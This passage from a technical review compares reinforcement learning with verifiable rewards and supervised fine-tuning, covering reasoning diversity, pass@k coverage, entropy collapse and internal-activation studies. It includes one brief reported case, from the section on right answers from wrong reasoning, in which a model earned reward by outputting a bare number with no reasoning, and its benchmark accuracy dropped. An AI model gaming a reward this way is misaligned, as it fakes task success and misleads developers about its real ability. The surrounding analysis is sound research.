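A larger $\beta$ means that a few kinds of sentence make up more of the model's reasoning. RLVR made $\beta$ about 2.5 times as large, and SFT cut it to about a third. If $\beta$ is 0.002 for a base model, the 100 most common nodes receive 37% of all visits. They would receive 68% after RLVR and 15% after SFT.

After RLVR, models also visited largely the same nodes as before, while SFT changed the pattern of visits much more. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning keeps a model close to its starting policy.

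These nodes represent kinds of sentence, not methods. One node contained remarks such as "Wow, this is getting messy." The SFT models also wrote longer answers, so they had more chances to reach rare nodes and contributed more of the sentences that defined the clusters. Some of the flattening after SFT may therefore come from length alone. The comparison between base and RLVR models is more reliable because each pair had the same length limit.

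Both RLVR and SFT made small loops in the graphs more common, which Matsutani and colleagues interpret as a sign of backtracking and checking. If they are right, RLVR increased search within an answer while making separate answers more alike. But each graph combines many answers, so a loop can also appear when two answers take the same steps in a different order.

### More varied activity inside the network

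Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, measured what happens inside a model as it answers. A transformer is a stack of blocks, and each block adds its output to a running total that later blocks read. Every block therefore has a link to the blocks after it. The researchers estimated a link's importance by how much the model's loss on its own answer would change without it:

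$$I(O, H) = -\langle \nabla_H L,\; O \rangle.$$

Here $O$ is the earlier block's output, and $\nabla_H L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $H$, the running total that the later block reads. This approximation gives the importance of every link at once, without removing them one by one.

The study compared four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters. The first model in each pair had gone through SFT, and the second had been trained further. Three of the second models were trained with PPO or GRPO. The fourth was trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses stored pairs of better and worse answers. To keep the comparison fair, the study used only questions that both models in a pair answered correctly, with answers of similar length.

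The table shows the results on GSM8K. They cover each answer only up to half the average answer length, or a tenth for the distilled Qwen pair because of memory limits.

| Starting model and further training | Change in average link strength | Entropy of link strengths | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath, GRPO | +13% | 0.14 → 0.32 | 402 → 249 |
| Mistral, PPO | +20% | 0.17 → 0.27 | 316 → 218 |
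| Distilled Qwen, GRPO | +15% | 0.16 → 0.26 | 766 → 560 |
| Qwen2.5, DPO | −1% | 0.11 → 0.13 | 781 → 673 |

After PPO or GRPO, the links were stronger on average, varied more in strength (higher entropy) and were less dominated by a few much stronger links (lower kurtosis). Results on two other mathematics datasets were broadly similar. The main exceptions came from very short excerpts, where Mistral's entropy fell on all three datasets.

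Zhang and colleagues attribute the change to on-policy sampling. They argue that a model that generates its own solutions is trained on a wider range of them, which strengthens parts of the network that SFT left mostly unused. DPO's stored answers would provide less variety. But the experiment doesn't include a comparison with more SFT, so it can't show whether further training of any kind would have had a similar effect. Entropy and kurtosis may also measure much the same thing. Entropy here is calculated from a histogram of link strengths, and if the bins have equal width, a few very strong links widen the range so much that nearly all the others fall into one bin. Weakening those few links would then raise entropy and lower kurtosis together.

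Even if the effect is real, it is weak evidence about how many reasoning paths a model uses, because a model could use many internal links to write the same solution every time. Matsutani and colleagues tested the same pair of models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B before reinforcement learning and AceReason-Nemotron-7B after it. The trained model's internal activity was more varied by Zhang and colleagues' measures, but its answers contained fewer distinct trajectories.

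Other internal measurements favour SFT. According to a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, Park and colleagues (2025) studied attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They found that SFT and distillation produced a set of new heads that contributed to reasoning, while GRPO activated far fewer. The survey also describes a proposal by Huang and colleagues (2025) to measure exploration from a model's hidden states instead of its token probabilities, because they consider token-level entropy a poor guide to how models operate. To serve as a count of reasoning paths, a hidden-state measure would still need to predict differences between complete solutions.

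### Backtracking on physics problems

Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, compared how models search within an answer. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on synthetic problems in quantum field theory, the framework behind particle physics. The model had to give each answer as a short Python function, and a program compared the function's outputs with those of the correct function on several inputs.

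The researchers trained one copy of the model with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers, and another with SFT on Qwen3-30B-A3B's correct solutions to the same problems. Each model made 100 attempts at 80 new problems of the same kind. The researchers searched these attempts for phrases that signal a correction, such as "Let me recalculate". The table gives the average number of corrections per attempt.

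| Attempts | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24.2 | 23.9 | 14.4 |
| Correct | 12.9 | 20.6 | 10.4 |
| Incorrect | 31.4 | 27.7 | 19.9 |

Reinforcement learning barely changed the total amount of backtracking, but the model backtracked much more in its successful attempts and somewhat less in its failed ones. Woodward and colleagues suggest that the model learned to spend its effort on problems it could solve. SFT reduced backtracking in both successful and failed attempts, even though it made the answers longer on average.

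Successful attempts could contain more corrections after reinforcement learning partly because the model solves harder problems, which may need more corrections. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 39.4% to 54.1%. If the original successes still averaged 12.9 corrections, the additional ones would have to average about 41 for the overall average to reach 20.6. Since even the starting model's failures averaged only 31.4, the model's behaviour on problems it could already solve probably changed too. Comparing the two models on the same problems would test this.

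The drop after SFT depends partly on the teacher. Woodward and colleagues tried three teachers, and one, gpt-oss-120B, wrote short solutions and backtracked less often than the student model. Solutions from Qwen3-30B-A3B produced the highest accuracy, perhaps because their style was closest to the student's, so the team chose it as the teacher. The SFT model may also have learned to signal corrections in its teacher's words, which the phrase search could miss.

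The SFT model backtracked less, but it gained more from extra attempts on the synthetic problems, which hints that its answers were more varied. With five attempts instead of one, its chance of getting at least one correct answer rose from 58.4% to 79.9%, compared with a rise from 54.1% to 71.5% for the reinforcement learning model. On problems adapted from research papers, though, extra attempts helped the reinforcement learning model slightly more.

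### When SFT narrows the answers

SFT can also make a model's answers much less varied. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) studied versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The study sampled 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks, from mathematics to creative writing, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. On average, SFT on 2.3 million reasoning traces removed 62% of the base model's diversity, while reinforcement learning directly from the base model removed 7%.

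Karouzos and colleagues measured a different part of the output from Matsutani and colleagues, which may be why their results look like opposites. Karouzos and colleagues removed the SFT model's reasoning before measuring and compared only its final answers. A model can reason in many different ways and still finish with nearly the same explanation.

On GSM8K, the reinforcement learning versions answered between 50% and 61% of problems correctly on one attempt, close to the base model's 56%. The fully trained reasoning model, which went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, answered 93% correctly. Training that barely changes a model's performance will probably leave much of its diversity in place. Some of the diversity that post-training removed was variety among wrong answers, which the researchers estimate accounts for about 40% of the loss in mathematics and more than 90% on one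 of the two programming tests.

The best evidence that SFT's effect depends on its data comes from giving the narrowed SFT model more SFT on examples from a wider range of sources. This recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity. The first dataset used only two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and Karouzos and colleagues think their similar solutions caused much of the narrowing. They caution that some of the recovery could come from retraining the narrowed model, regardless of the data.

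The effect of reinforcement learning also depended on the earlier training. After SFT and DPO, it restored about 4% of the base model's diversity in the reasoning model but removed about 5% in the version trained on broader data.

### Choosing a fair SFT baseline

The effect of SFT on diversity varies, so a comparison with reinforcement learning depends heavily on the source of the training examples. In Matsutani and colleagues' main comparison, the SFT models were trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, while the RLVR models had to find solutions themselves. DeepSeek-R1 had also been trained partly by reinforcement learning, so some of the variety that SFT added may have come from another model's exploration.

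As a check, Matsutani and colleagues trained the smallest base model on a dataset with one solution per problem. SFT still increased the number of correct trajectories, so the original result doesn't depend on seeing several solutions to each problem. But these solutions also came from outside the base model, and the researchers did not match the problems used for SFT and RLVR.

A fair experiment would start both methods from the same base model, use the same prompts and give them equal compute, including the compute used to generate the SFT solutions. A developer choosing between distillation and reinforcement learning would want those solutions to come from the strongest available teacher. A researcher studying the training methods themselves should instead fine-tune the base model on its own correct answers, so that neither method gets outside solutions.

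Woodward and colleagues come close to the developer's comparison, with the same starting model, the same problems and a known teacher. But their starting model was already distilled, and they did not match compute. Their reinforcement learning run generated about 280,000 rollouts before the checkpoint they selected, while each SFT run took between one and five hours on four GPUs. They also counted corrections within answers instead of comparing the methods used across answers. Hou and colleagues did compare methods, but their best SFT data came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning.

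A better test would include the comparison missing from Hou and colleagues' experiment, SFT on the model's own latest correct answers. It would then label the methods used in equal numbers of correct answers from each trained model. Wang and colleagues' path-finding results suggest that this kind of SFT would reduce diversity too. If it narrowed the model's methods as much as RLVR did, the extra variety in Matsutani and colleagues' SFT models probably came from their teacher.

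## Does reinforcement learning give a model reasoning it did not have?

If training makes a model's answers more alike, the model may lose solutions that its base model found only occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave base models and their RLVR-trained versions many attempts at the same problems. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models solved more when both had enough attempts, and this lead often grew as training continued. The researchers concluded that current RLVR methods make existing reasoning more reliable but don't add new reasoning.

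They had two other reasons for this conclusion. First, they measured how probable the trained models' solutions were under the base models, and found that the base models could already produce them. Second, distillation from a stronger model did expand what a model could solve, so pass@k can detect an expansion when there is one, although distillation has the advantage of a teacher that can already solve the problems.

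### Where the curves cross

The number of attempts a base model needs to catch up varies widely. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 competition problems. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, trained the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. Both studies sampled 256 answers per test problem. The table gives the percentage of problems solved within $k$ attempts, before and after training with GRPO.

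| Test and base model | Version | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Base | 64.5 | 83.8 | 90.8 | 94.0 | 96.2 |
| | Trained | 77.5 | 84.6 | 88.3 | 91.0 | 93.0 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Base | 7.4 | 16.0 | 26.4 | 36.9 | 53.3 |
| | Trained | 10.8 | 19.1 | 26.3 | 36.2 | 46.7 |
| Omni-MATH, Qwen2.5-7B | Base | 10.2 | 22.4 | 39.2 | 57.8 | 69.1 |
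| | Trained | 25.1 | 36.8 | 49.6 | 60.8 | 68.3 |
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B | Base | 34.5 | 61.0 | 82.0 | 93.0 | 96.2 |
| | Trained | 74.1 | 88.4 | 95.1 | 96.8 | 97.2 |

On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B overtakes the version trained with reinforcement learning by the eighth attempt, but the closely related Qwen2.5-7B does not catch up with its own trained version within 256 attempts. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also overtakes its trained version on the AIME, at around the sixteenth attempt. Qwen2.5-7B needs more than 64 attempts to do so on Omni-MATH.

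Some of the gaps are also small. The AIME has only 30 problems, so the difference at 256 attempts amounts to two problems. On Omni-MATH, the trained model's score, an average of three runs that ranged from 67.6% to 68.9%, is barely distinguishable from the base model's 69.1%. The losses are clearest on benchmarks of intermediate difficulty. On OlympiadBench, a set of 675 problems from international competitions, Yuan and colleagues found that plain REINFORCE lowered pass@256 from 78.5% to 68.7%.

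### Getting more from the base model without training

If RLVR only makes a model's better answers more likely, a different way of sampling from the base model might have the same effect. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested this idea. According to *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026), Karan and Du matched the performance of RLVR-trained models by resampling answers from the base model, guided by the probabilities the model assigned to them.

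A simple calculation shows why this can work. Suppose a sampler raises the probability of each answer to a power $\alpha$ and rescales the results to sum to one:

$$p'(y) \propto p(y)^{\alpha}.$$

In the earlier quadratic example, the base model factors with probability 0.5, completes the square with probability 0.2 and guesses with probability 0.3. With $\alpha = 4$, these probabilities become 0.87, 0.02 and 0.11, so the chance of a right answer rises from 70% to 89% without any reward. But if the base model guessed with probability 0.5 and factored with probability 0.3, the same procedure would lower the chance of a right answer from 50% to 13%.

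This kind of sharpening helps only when the model's most probable answers tend to be correct. Karan and Du's result suggests that their base models already ranked answers well on the tasks they tested, and that the reward added little information beyond what was in the base models' probabilities. The result is weaker evidence about hard problems, where a base model's most common answer is usually wrong. Two systems with the same average score may also solve different problems.

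### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Pass@k counts an attempt as a success if the final answer is right, however the model reached it. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 23% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 256 attempts and a 64% chance in 1,024. A model's guesses are better than random, so its chances could be higher.

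Wen, Liu and colleagues raised an objection of this kind in 2025, arguing that pass@k credits base models with lucky answers and that RLVR does encourage correct reasoning. The objection is strongest when $k$ is large and the test has few possible answers. Yuan and colleagues note that Yue and colleagues reported their AIME decline at 1,024 attempts. However, according to Qu's *Primitives and Paths* (2026), Yue and colleagues also checked a random sample of the base models' successful solutions for valid reasoning. That check answers part of the objection, though a sample can't show how each hard problem was solved.

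Rewarding lucky answers can also make a model worse at mathematics. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a hard geometry problem for which Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B earned the reward by writing only the number 40, with no reasoning. When the researchers trained the model on this one problem, it kept earning the reward, but its average answer shrank from 511 tokens to 46 and its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 65.0% to 48.4%.

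Answer formatting also affects the comparison. Yuan and colleagues counted an answer as correct if any boxed expression in it was right, and this more lenient rule raised the base model's scores on every benchmark. They concluded that some of the early gains from RLVR come from learning the expected answer format. Single-attempt accuracy can therefore overstate what a trained model has learned. Pass@k can also overstate the base model's reasoning ability. A fair comparison would check the reasoning of both models, because a trained model can also guess correctly.

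### More training on the same problems

Another reply to Yue and colleagues is that most experiments stop too early. *ProRL* (2025) argues that prolonged reinforcement learning can expand what a model is able to solve. Yuan and colleagues found that more training did the opposite when it repeated the same 7,500 problems. They trained their model for 20 epochs, or complete passes through the dataset. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on OlympiadBench and MinervaMath, a set of 272 undergraduate-level problems, rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

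The researchers call this overtraining. By the end, the model solved 64% of the training problems on at least seven of eight attempts, up from 16%, but its accuracy on MATH-500 had stopped improving after epoch 5. Stopping earlier would have avoided only some of the loss in pass@256. The base model averaged 79.7% on the two harder benchmarks, and about half of the total drop from that figure had already happened by epoch 5, while single-attempt accuracy was still rising quickly.

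This experiment shows that the number of training steps is not enough to predict whether coverage will grow. It doesn't test ProRL's claim very directly, since a longer run can also use new or harder problems.

### Why one success in eight can be enough

Yuan and colleagues also give a reason to expect pass@256 to fall. Most training updates are for problems that the model can already solve within 256 attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, a small increase in $p$ changes pass@k at the rate

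$$\frac{d}{dp}\Big[1-(1-p)^k\Big] = k(1-p)^{k-1}.$$

With $k = 256$, this rate is 256 when $p$ is zero and about $4 \times 10^{-13}$ when $p$ is 1/8. RLVR often uses eight rollouts per problem, so the lowest observable success rate above zero is 1/8. A model that succeeded 1/8 of the time would have about a one in 700 trillion chance of failing 256 times in a row. Updates on such a problem can improve pass@1 but can barely raise pass@256.

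A problem solved once in eight rollouts can still have a true success rate far below 1/8. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of solving each of 1,000 problems. About eight will be solved at least once in eight rollouts. By Yuan and colleagues' reasoning, those eight would almost certainly be solved within 256 attempts, but their actual pass@256 is 23%. The estimate works much better for ordinary training problems. If every success rate from 0 to 1 were equally likely beforehand, the expected pass@256 after one success in eight would be 99.9%.

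The argument also covers only one problem at a time. Training on a problem the model can already solve might teach it something it can use on another problem. The update would then widen the range of problems the model can solve, even if it didn't raise pass@256 on the first problem. Whether this happens is an empirical question.

Yuan and colleagues addressed this question by limiting updates to problems with 0, 1, 4 or 8 successes in eight rollouts. Training only on problems with no observed success raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. Training on problems with more successes could lower pass@256, and the drop grew with the number of successes. They see this as evidence that RLVR can expand a model's reasoning and that updates on already solved problems hide the gain.

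Yuan and colleagues' result better supports the narrower conclusion that pass@256 could rise because the model's answers became more varied, without the model learning any new method. When all eight rollouts are wrong, the model has no correct solution to learn from. Ordinary GRPO would make no update, but they gave every wrong answer a fixed reward of −1, so training made all eight less likely. As in the earlier comparison of successes and failures, this leaves more probability for alternatives.

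Many of these problems were not really unsolved, either. If a model has a 99% chance of solving a problem within 256 attempts, it still has an 87% chance of failing all of its first eight. The experiment shows that the choice of problems affects coverage, but it provides little evidence about whether training gives a model new reasoning. It also used one run for each setting.

### Problems gained and problems lost

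A fall in pass@256 can hide gains, because it reflects only the difference between the number of problems a model newly solves and the number it no longer solves. Yuan and colleagues counted both on three benchmarks outside the training set. Given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model solved 711 problems and failed to solve the other 265.

| After 20 epochs | Number of problems | With five or more correct answers in 256 |
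|---|---|---|
| Solved only by the trained model | 38 | 3 |
| Solved only by the base model | 152 | 32 |

The last column helps separate real changes from luck. If a problem's success rate hasn't changed, a correct answer is equally likely to come from either model's 256 attempts, so five correct answers would all come from the trained model about 3% of the time. Only three gains meet this standard, and with 265 problems, a few such cases could be luck, but the losses are much better supported.

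More problems were solved at some point during training. After two epochs the model had solved 70 of the 265, though again only three had five or more correct answers. Across the six checkpoints the researchers tested, the model solved half of the 265 at least once and 68 at two checkpoints in a row. But a problem can go from unsolved to solved without any learning. A problem with a 0.3% success rate has a 46% chance of going unsolved in one set of 256 attempts and a 54% chance of being solved in the next.

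The losses were mostly on problems that the base model rarely solved. Of the 152 lost problems, 120 had fewer than five correct answers from the base model, a measured success rate below 2%. Zhou predicts this pattern because such problems rarely contribute a training signal, while updates from easier problems continue to sharpen the model and may remove the rare solutions.

To test the prediction, Zhou sorted 3,000 problems by how often the base model solved them. In the boundary group, the base model solved each problem in fewer than 10% of attempts but had a better than 40% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). GRPO lowered pass@256 in this group by 39 percentage points on average. An alternative method that keeps the trained model close to the base model on risky problems nearly eliminated this drop.

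Zhou's figures are inconsistent, however. The paper reports that GRPO lost an average of 654 problems from the boundary group but only 201 from the whole set, which is impossible because the set contains the group. A loss of 654 problems is also hard to reconcile with the fall of less than one percentage point in overall pass@256. Until Zhou explains the difference, Yuan and colleagues' counts are better evidence that rare solutions are most at risk.

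### Putting known skills together

Competition mathematics is a poor test of whether reinforcement learning adds new reasoning, because nobody knows exactly what the base model has already seen. A controlled task avoids this problem. Qu describes an experiment in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) in which researchers taught models individual functions, such as $f$ and $g$, but withheld the combination $f(g(x))$. Reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine the functions, and the skill carried over to new settings. Kong and colleagues' string puzzles, described earlier, gave a similar result.

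Qu's own experiment shows when this can fail. It uses two operations on strings of five digits. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum. Applying them in that order turns 40719 into 07194 and then 37194. Each problem requires two to four operations, including at least one of each kind.

Qu taught three small models the operations separately, and also trained some versions on 100 or 300 examples that combined the operations. GRPO then rewarded a solution only if all of it was correct, including every intermediate string. The table shows pass@64 on new problems before and after GRPO, averaged over three training runs.

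| Training before GRPO | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both operations separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 50.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both, plus 100 combined examples | 18.0% → 48.2% | 63.3% → 99.1% | 7.3% → 32.2% |
| Both, plus 300 combined examples | 89.3% → 100% | 98.7% → 99.8% | 53.3% → 97.1% |
| One operation, plus 300 combined examples | 3.3% → 37.6% | 2.0% → 24.2% | 9.3% → 55.1% |

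All the models in the first row could perform each operation almost perfectly, but the two Qwen models learned nothing from GRPO. Gemma had also solved none of the test problems before training, but Qu found that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. Those rare successes were apparently enough for it to start learning. This agrees with the theory discussed earlier, in which outcome rewards can't help until the model produces its first success.

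The table also shows reinforcement learning raising pass@k at a fairly large $k$, sometimes by 40 percentage points or more. This is hard to reconcile with a general claim that RLVR can only narrow the set of problems a model solves. Qu argues that the result depends on the starting model. A model that already solves most problems within the available attempts can mainly become more reliable, while one that solves few but has the necessary skills can also learn to solve more of them.

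It is less clear how far the trained models had learned to combine skills in general. Only 22 sequences of two to four operations use both kinds, so a model could learn them one at a time. Gemma's average pass@1 after training was 47.6%, almost as high as its pass@64. It apparently solved some problems nearly every time and others never, as we would expect if it had learned only some of the 22 sequences.

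Measuring the separate skills was also unreliable. The models in the last row got almost every problem wrong when Qu asked them to perform the missing operation alone, even though they used it correctly in combined problems. Qu acknowledges that the experiment doesn't show that measuring separate skills is better than measuring how often a model produces full solutions.

### Looking for new reasoning inside the network

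Some researchers have looked for new reasoning in a model's internal activity. According to Bangera and Gupta, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) found that base models' activations already contain directions associated with reasoning, and concluded that post-training teaches a model when to use them. That study compared models before and after training, whereas Bangera and Gupta followed one model, OLMo-2-1B, through 13 checkpoints of its reinforcement learning.

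Researchers inserted arithmetic mistakes into correct solutions to GSM8K problems and trained simple classifiers called probes to detect the mistakes from the model's internal activity. They scored each probe by how often it would rank an example with a mistake above one without, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For one type of mistake, the scores stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 at all 13 checkpoints, and the differences were within the measurement error. The researchers also trained probes to distinguish early checkpoints from late ones. These probes scored 0.93 at the final answer but close to chance during the reasoning.

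Bangera and Gupta conclude that RLVR changed how the model gives its answer but not how it reasons. The probes suggest that the model encoded these arithmetic mistakes in much the same way throughout. But recognising a wrong sum is only one part of reasoning. A model could learn a better plan for a problem, or become more likely to act on a mistake it has noticed, without changing how it represents the mistake.

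There was also little improvement to explain, since the model's single-attempt accuracy rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%. Its pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, which the researchers say proves that the knowledge was already there. The test had 128 problems, so the model went from solving 121 to solving 124. Three more problems are weak evidence of any change, and we would not expect pure sharpening to raise pass@256. The earliest checkpoint had already been through 200 steps of reinforcement learning, so none of these scores describes the model before that training began.

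The study of sample difficulty concluded the opposite, that reinforcement learning builds some reasoning behaviours from scratch. It used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. It scored each feature by how strongly and selectively it responded to words associated with reasoning, then tracked the scores through the training of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The scores of thirteen features started near zero and rose steadily.

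The researchers interpreted four of the 13. One responds to the standard sentence that introduces a final answer, and another to the phrase "we can write" before an equation. The others respond to the openings of structured solution steps and to words such as "test" and "using". These could be signs of new reasoning habits, but they could also reflect a change in wording. A feature that responds to a phrase will become more active if the model writes the phrase more often, even if the base model could already use it.

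The method also makes new features easier to find than lost ones. The researchers trained the autoencoder on the final model, so its features describe that model best, and then applied it to earlier checkpoints, starting after two training steps. A low score at an early checkpoint could mean that the base model represented the same idea differently.

Another of the study's experiments suggests that new features don't necessarily mean better reasoning. Training only on problems the base model had failed in all eight attempts produced 35 features that didn't emerge with easier problems. Training on medium-difficulty problems produced only four features unique to that training. But training on the hard problems raised the model's average score across five mathematics benchmarks only from 30.9% to 31.9%, while training on problems the base model had solved at least once in eight attempts raised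 it to 38.1%.

To help distinguish new features from new wording, researchers could give the base model and the trained model the same text, including phrases the trained model uses more often, and compare their internal activity. If a feature is active in both models, reinforcement learning has changed how often the model writes such text. If it is active only in the trained model, the case for a new internal process is stronger. Researchers would then need to turn the feature off and see whether the model can no longer solve the problems it had learned to solve.

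### What 256 failures can show

A language model gives every possible sequence of tokens some probability, so no solution is impossible for a base model. If the model fails a problem in all 256 attempts, that only rules out success rates above about 1.2%, with 95% confidence. A model that solves a problem 0.5% of the time still has a 28% chance of failing all 256 attempts.

That rate may still be high enough for reinforcement learning. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the model made 160 attempts at each training problem over 20 epochs. If its success rate on a problem stayed at 0.5%, it would have a 55% chance of producing at least one correct answer to reinforce. A model can therefore learn to solve a problem that seemed beyond it in evaluation, and its later success would not prove that training created the solution.

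The way researchers sample answers can hide even fairly likely solutions. Yuan et al. and Zhou both used a temperature of 0.6 and nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens needed to reach a set total probability, here 95%. Suppose a solution depends on a token that the model gives a probability of 10%, while the main alternative has 90%. Lowering the temperature to 0.6 reduces the 10% to 2.5%. The alternative then has 97.5%, which passes the threshold on its own, so the sampler always discards the other token and the solution never appears, however many answers are sampled.

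These settings can affect a trained model even more, because its probabilities are usually more concentrated. Some of the fall in pass@256 may therefore come from solutions that the trained model could still produce but that are never sampled under these settings. Repeating the measurements at a temperature of 1 without nucleus sampling would show how much of the fall the settings cause.

So whether an ability is "new" is a matter of degree. A solution that a base model finds once in 100,000 attempts is already in its distribution, but it is out of reach in practice. Training that raises the rate to one in two is mathematically amplification, but it gives the user an ability they didn't have before. Yue and colleagues found that trained models' solutions lie within the base model's distribution, but this doesn't settle how large an increase in the success rate should count as a new ability.

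### Designing a more decisive test

A better experiment would define "new" in advance. For example, researchers could require that the base model succeed less than once in 100,000 attempts and that the trained model succeed at least half the time. Confirming the base model's rate by sampling would take about 300,000 attempts on each problem, all of them failures, which is feasible for a few dozen short problems but not for a large benchmark.

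The models' own probabilities could reduce the cost. Let $\pi_0$ be the base model, $\pi_1$ the trained model, and $r(y)$ equal 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise. The base model's success rate $p_0$ satisfies

$$p_0 \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_1}\left[\,r(y)\,\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi_1(y)}\right].$$

Researchers would sample solutions from the trained model, keep the correct ones and calculate how much less probable they are under the base model. This can show that the base model had a real chance of solving a problem it never solved in testing. But the estimate becomes very noisy for long solutions, and it can miss correct solutions that the trained model rarely writes. A low estimate would not prove that the base model could not have reached the answer another way.

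The test problems would need to be new, with too many possible answers for guessing to work and with steps that a program can check. Qu proposes measuring the base model's separate skills before training, then giving it the first few steps of a correct solution and seeing whether it can finish. If the model can perform every step but rarely completes the whole solution alone, it lacks the ability to combine them. The problems should also require combinations that appear in neither the earlier training nor the reinforcement learning. Otherwise, the trained model might succeed by learning a short list of combinations.

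Finally, the experiment would need several training runs, and it would need to compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on the model's own latest correct answers, a comparison that earlier studies also lacked. If only reinforcement learning taught the new combinations, that would be evidence that its update adds something beyond repeated sampling and checking, most likely by making some answers less probable.

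## Why does exploration fade as training goes on?

The solutions that models lose during RLVR are mostly ones the base model rarely found. An ordinary policy gradient tends to cause these losses even when the rare solutions are always correct, because it most strongly reinforces whatever the model already does often.

### A correct method that loses ground

Suppose a model tries to solve a quadratic equation by factoring with probability 0.6, by completing the square with probability 0.3 and by guessing with probability 0.1. The first two methods always earn a reward of 1 and guessing always earns 0, so the average reward is 0.9. Each method's advantage here is its reward minus 0.9. Averaged over the model's samples, a policy-gradient step changes each method's logit in proportion to its probability times its advantage. The last column shows the result of a step of size 1.

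| Method | Probability | Advantage | Change in logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factoring (correct) | 0.600 | +0.1 | +0.06 | 0.614 |
| Completing the square (correct) | 0.300 | +0.1 | +0.03 | 0.298 |
| Guessing (wrong) | 0.100 | −0.9 | −0.09 | 0.088 |

Factoring's logit rises twice as much because the model samples factoring twice as often. Completing the square never fails, and its logit also rises, but its probability falls slightly because factoring's logit rises more. Repeated steps widen the gap, as in the earlier quadratic example.

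The natural policy gradient would avoid this. It corrects for how strongly each parameter affects the model's probabilities, so it changes logits in proportion to the advantage alone. The logits of both correct methods would rise by 0.1, so factoring would stay exactly twice as probable as completing the square. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* that developers rarely use this method on language models because the calculation takes too long.

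### Losing a method by chance

Chance alone can also eliminate a correct method, as Wang, Shen and colleagues proved for path-finding. For example, suppose a model solves quadratic equations by factoring half the time and by completing the square the other half, and both methods are reliable. Each round of training resets this split to match the model's latest 16 correct answers. If nine of them use factoring and seven complete the square, the split becomes 56% and 44%, and the next round starts from there.

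On average, the chance that two answers use different methods shrinks by a sixteenth each round. It starts at 50% and falls to 2% after 50 rounds, by which time the model has usually lost one method. Population geneticists call the same process genetic drift. A method's chance of being the one that remains equals its initial share, so a method that starts at 30% disappears 70% of the time, even though it never failed.

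Real updates are much smaller than this. If each round moved the mix only a tenth of the way, the same loss would take about 100 times as many rounds. GRPO also avoids this drift on problems the model always solves. Chance matters more for rare methods. For example, a method with a 5% probability is missing from 44% of groups of 16. Once another method has become more common by chance, the average update increases the difference.

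### What makes entropy fall

Cui and colleagues derive a general rule for how a small update changes entropy:

$$\Delta H \approx -\,\text{Cov}_{a \sim \pi}\big(\log \pi(a),\; \Delta z_a\big),$$

where $\Delta z_a$ is the change in the logit of choice $a$. Entropy falls when the choices that gain are mostly ones the model already preferred, and rises when they are mostly rare ones. For the step in the table, the rule predicts a fall of 0.0238, and the exact fall is 0.0237, from 0.898 to 0.874. If only guessing earned the reward, every sign in the table would flip and entropy would rise by about the same amount.

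Entropy usually falls because a pretrained model's likely answers are right more often than its unlikely ones. Cui and colleagues checked the rule by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and comparing the covariance with the measured change in entropy. The two followed similar curves, and the covariance stayed positive throughout. It was smaller on hard problems, where the model's probabilities are a weaker guide to which answers are correct. A tiny share of tokens accounted for much of the effect. At the first training step, the average contribution to the covariance was 0.003 across all tokens and 5.65 among the top 0.02%.

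This derivation assumes a tabular softmax policy, in which training can adjust every logit separately. A real network computes its logits from shared weights, so changing one changes others. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, drop this assumption and require only that each update is small. They prove that if a sampled token's probability is above a certain threshold, reinforcing the token lowers entropy and penalising it raises entropy. The threshold is a weighted average, on a logarithmic scale, of the probabilities of the alternatives. In the example above, the threshold for factoring is about 25%. Factoring has a probability of 60%, so reinforcing it lowers entropy.

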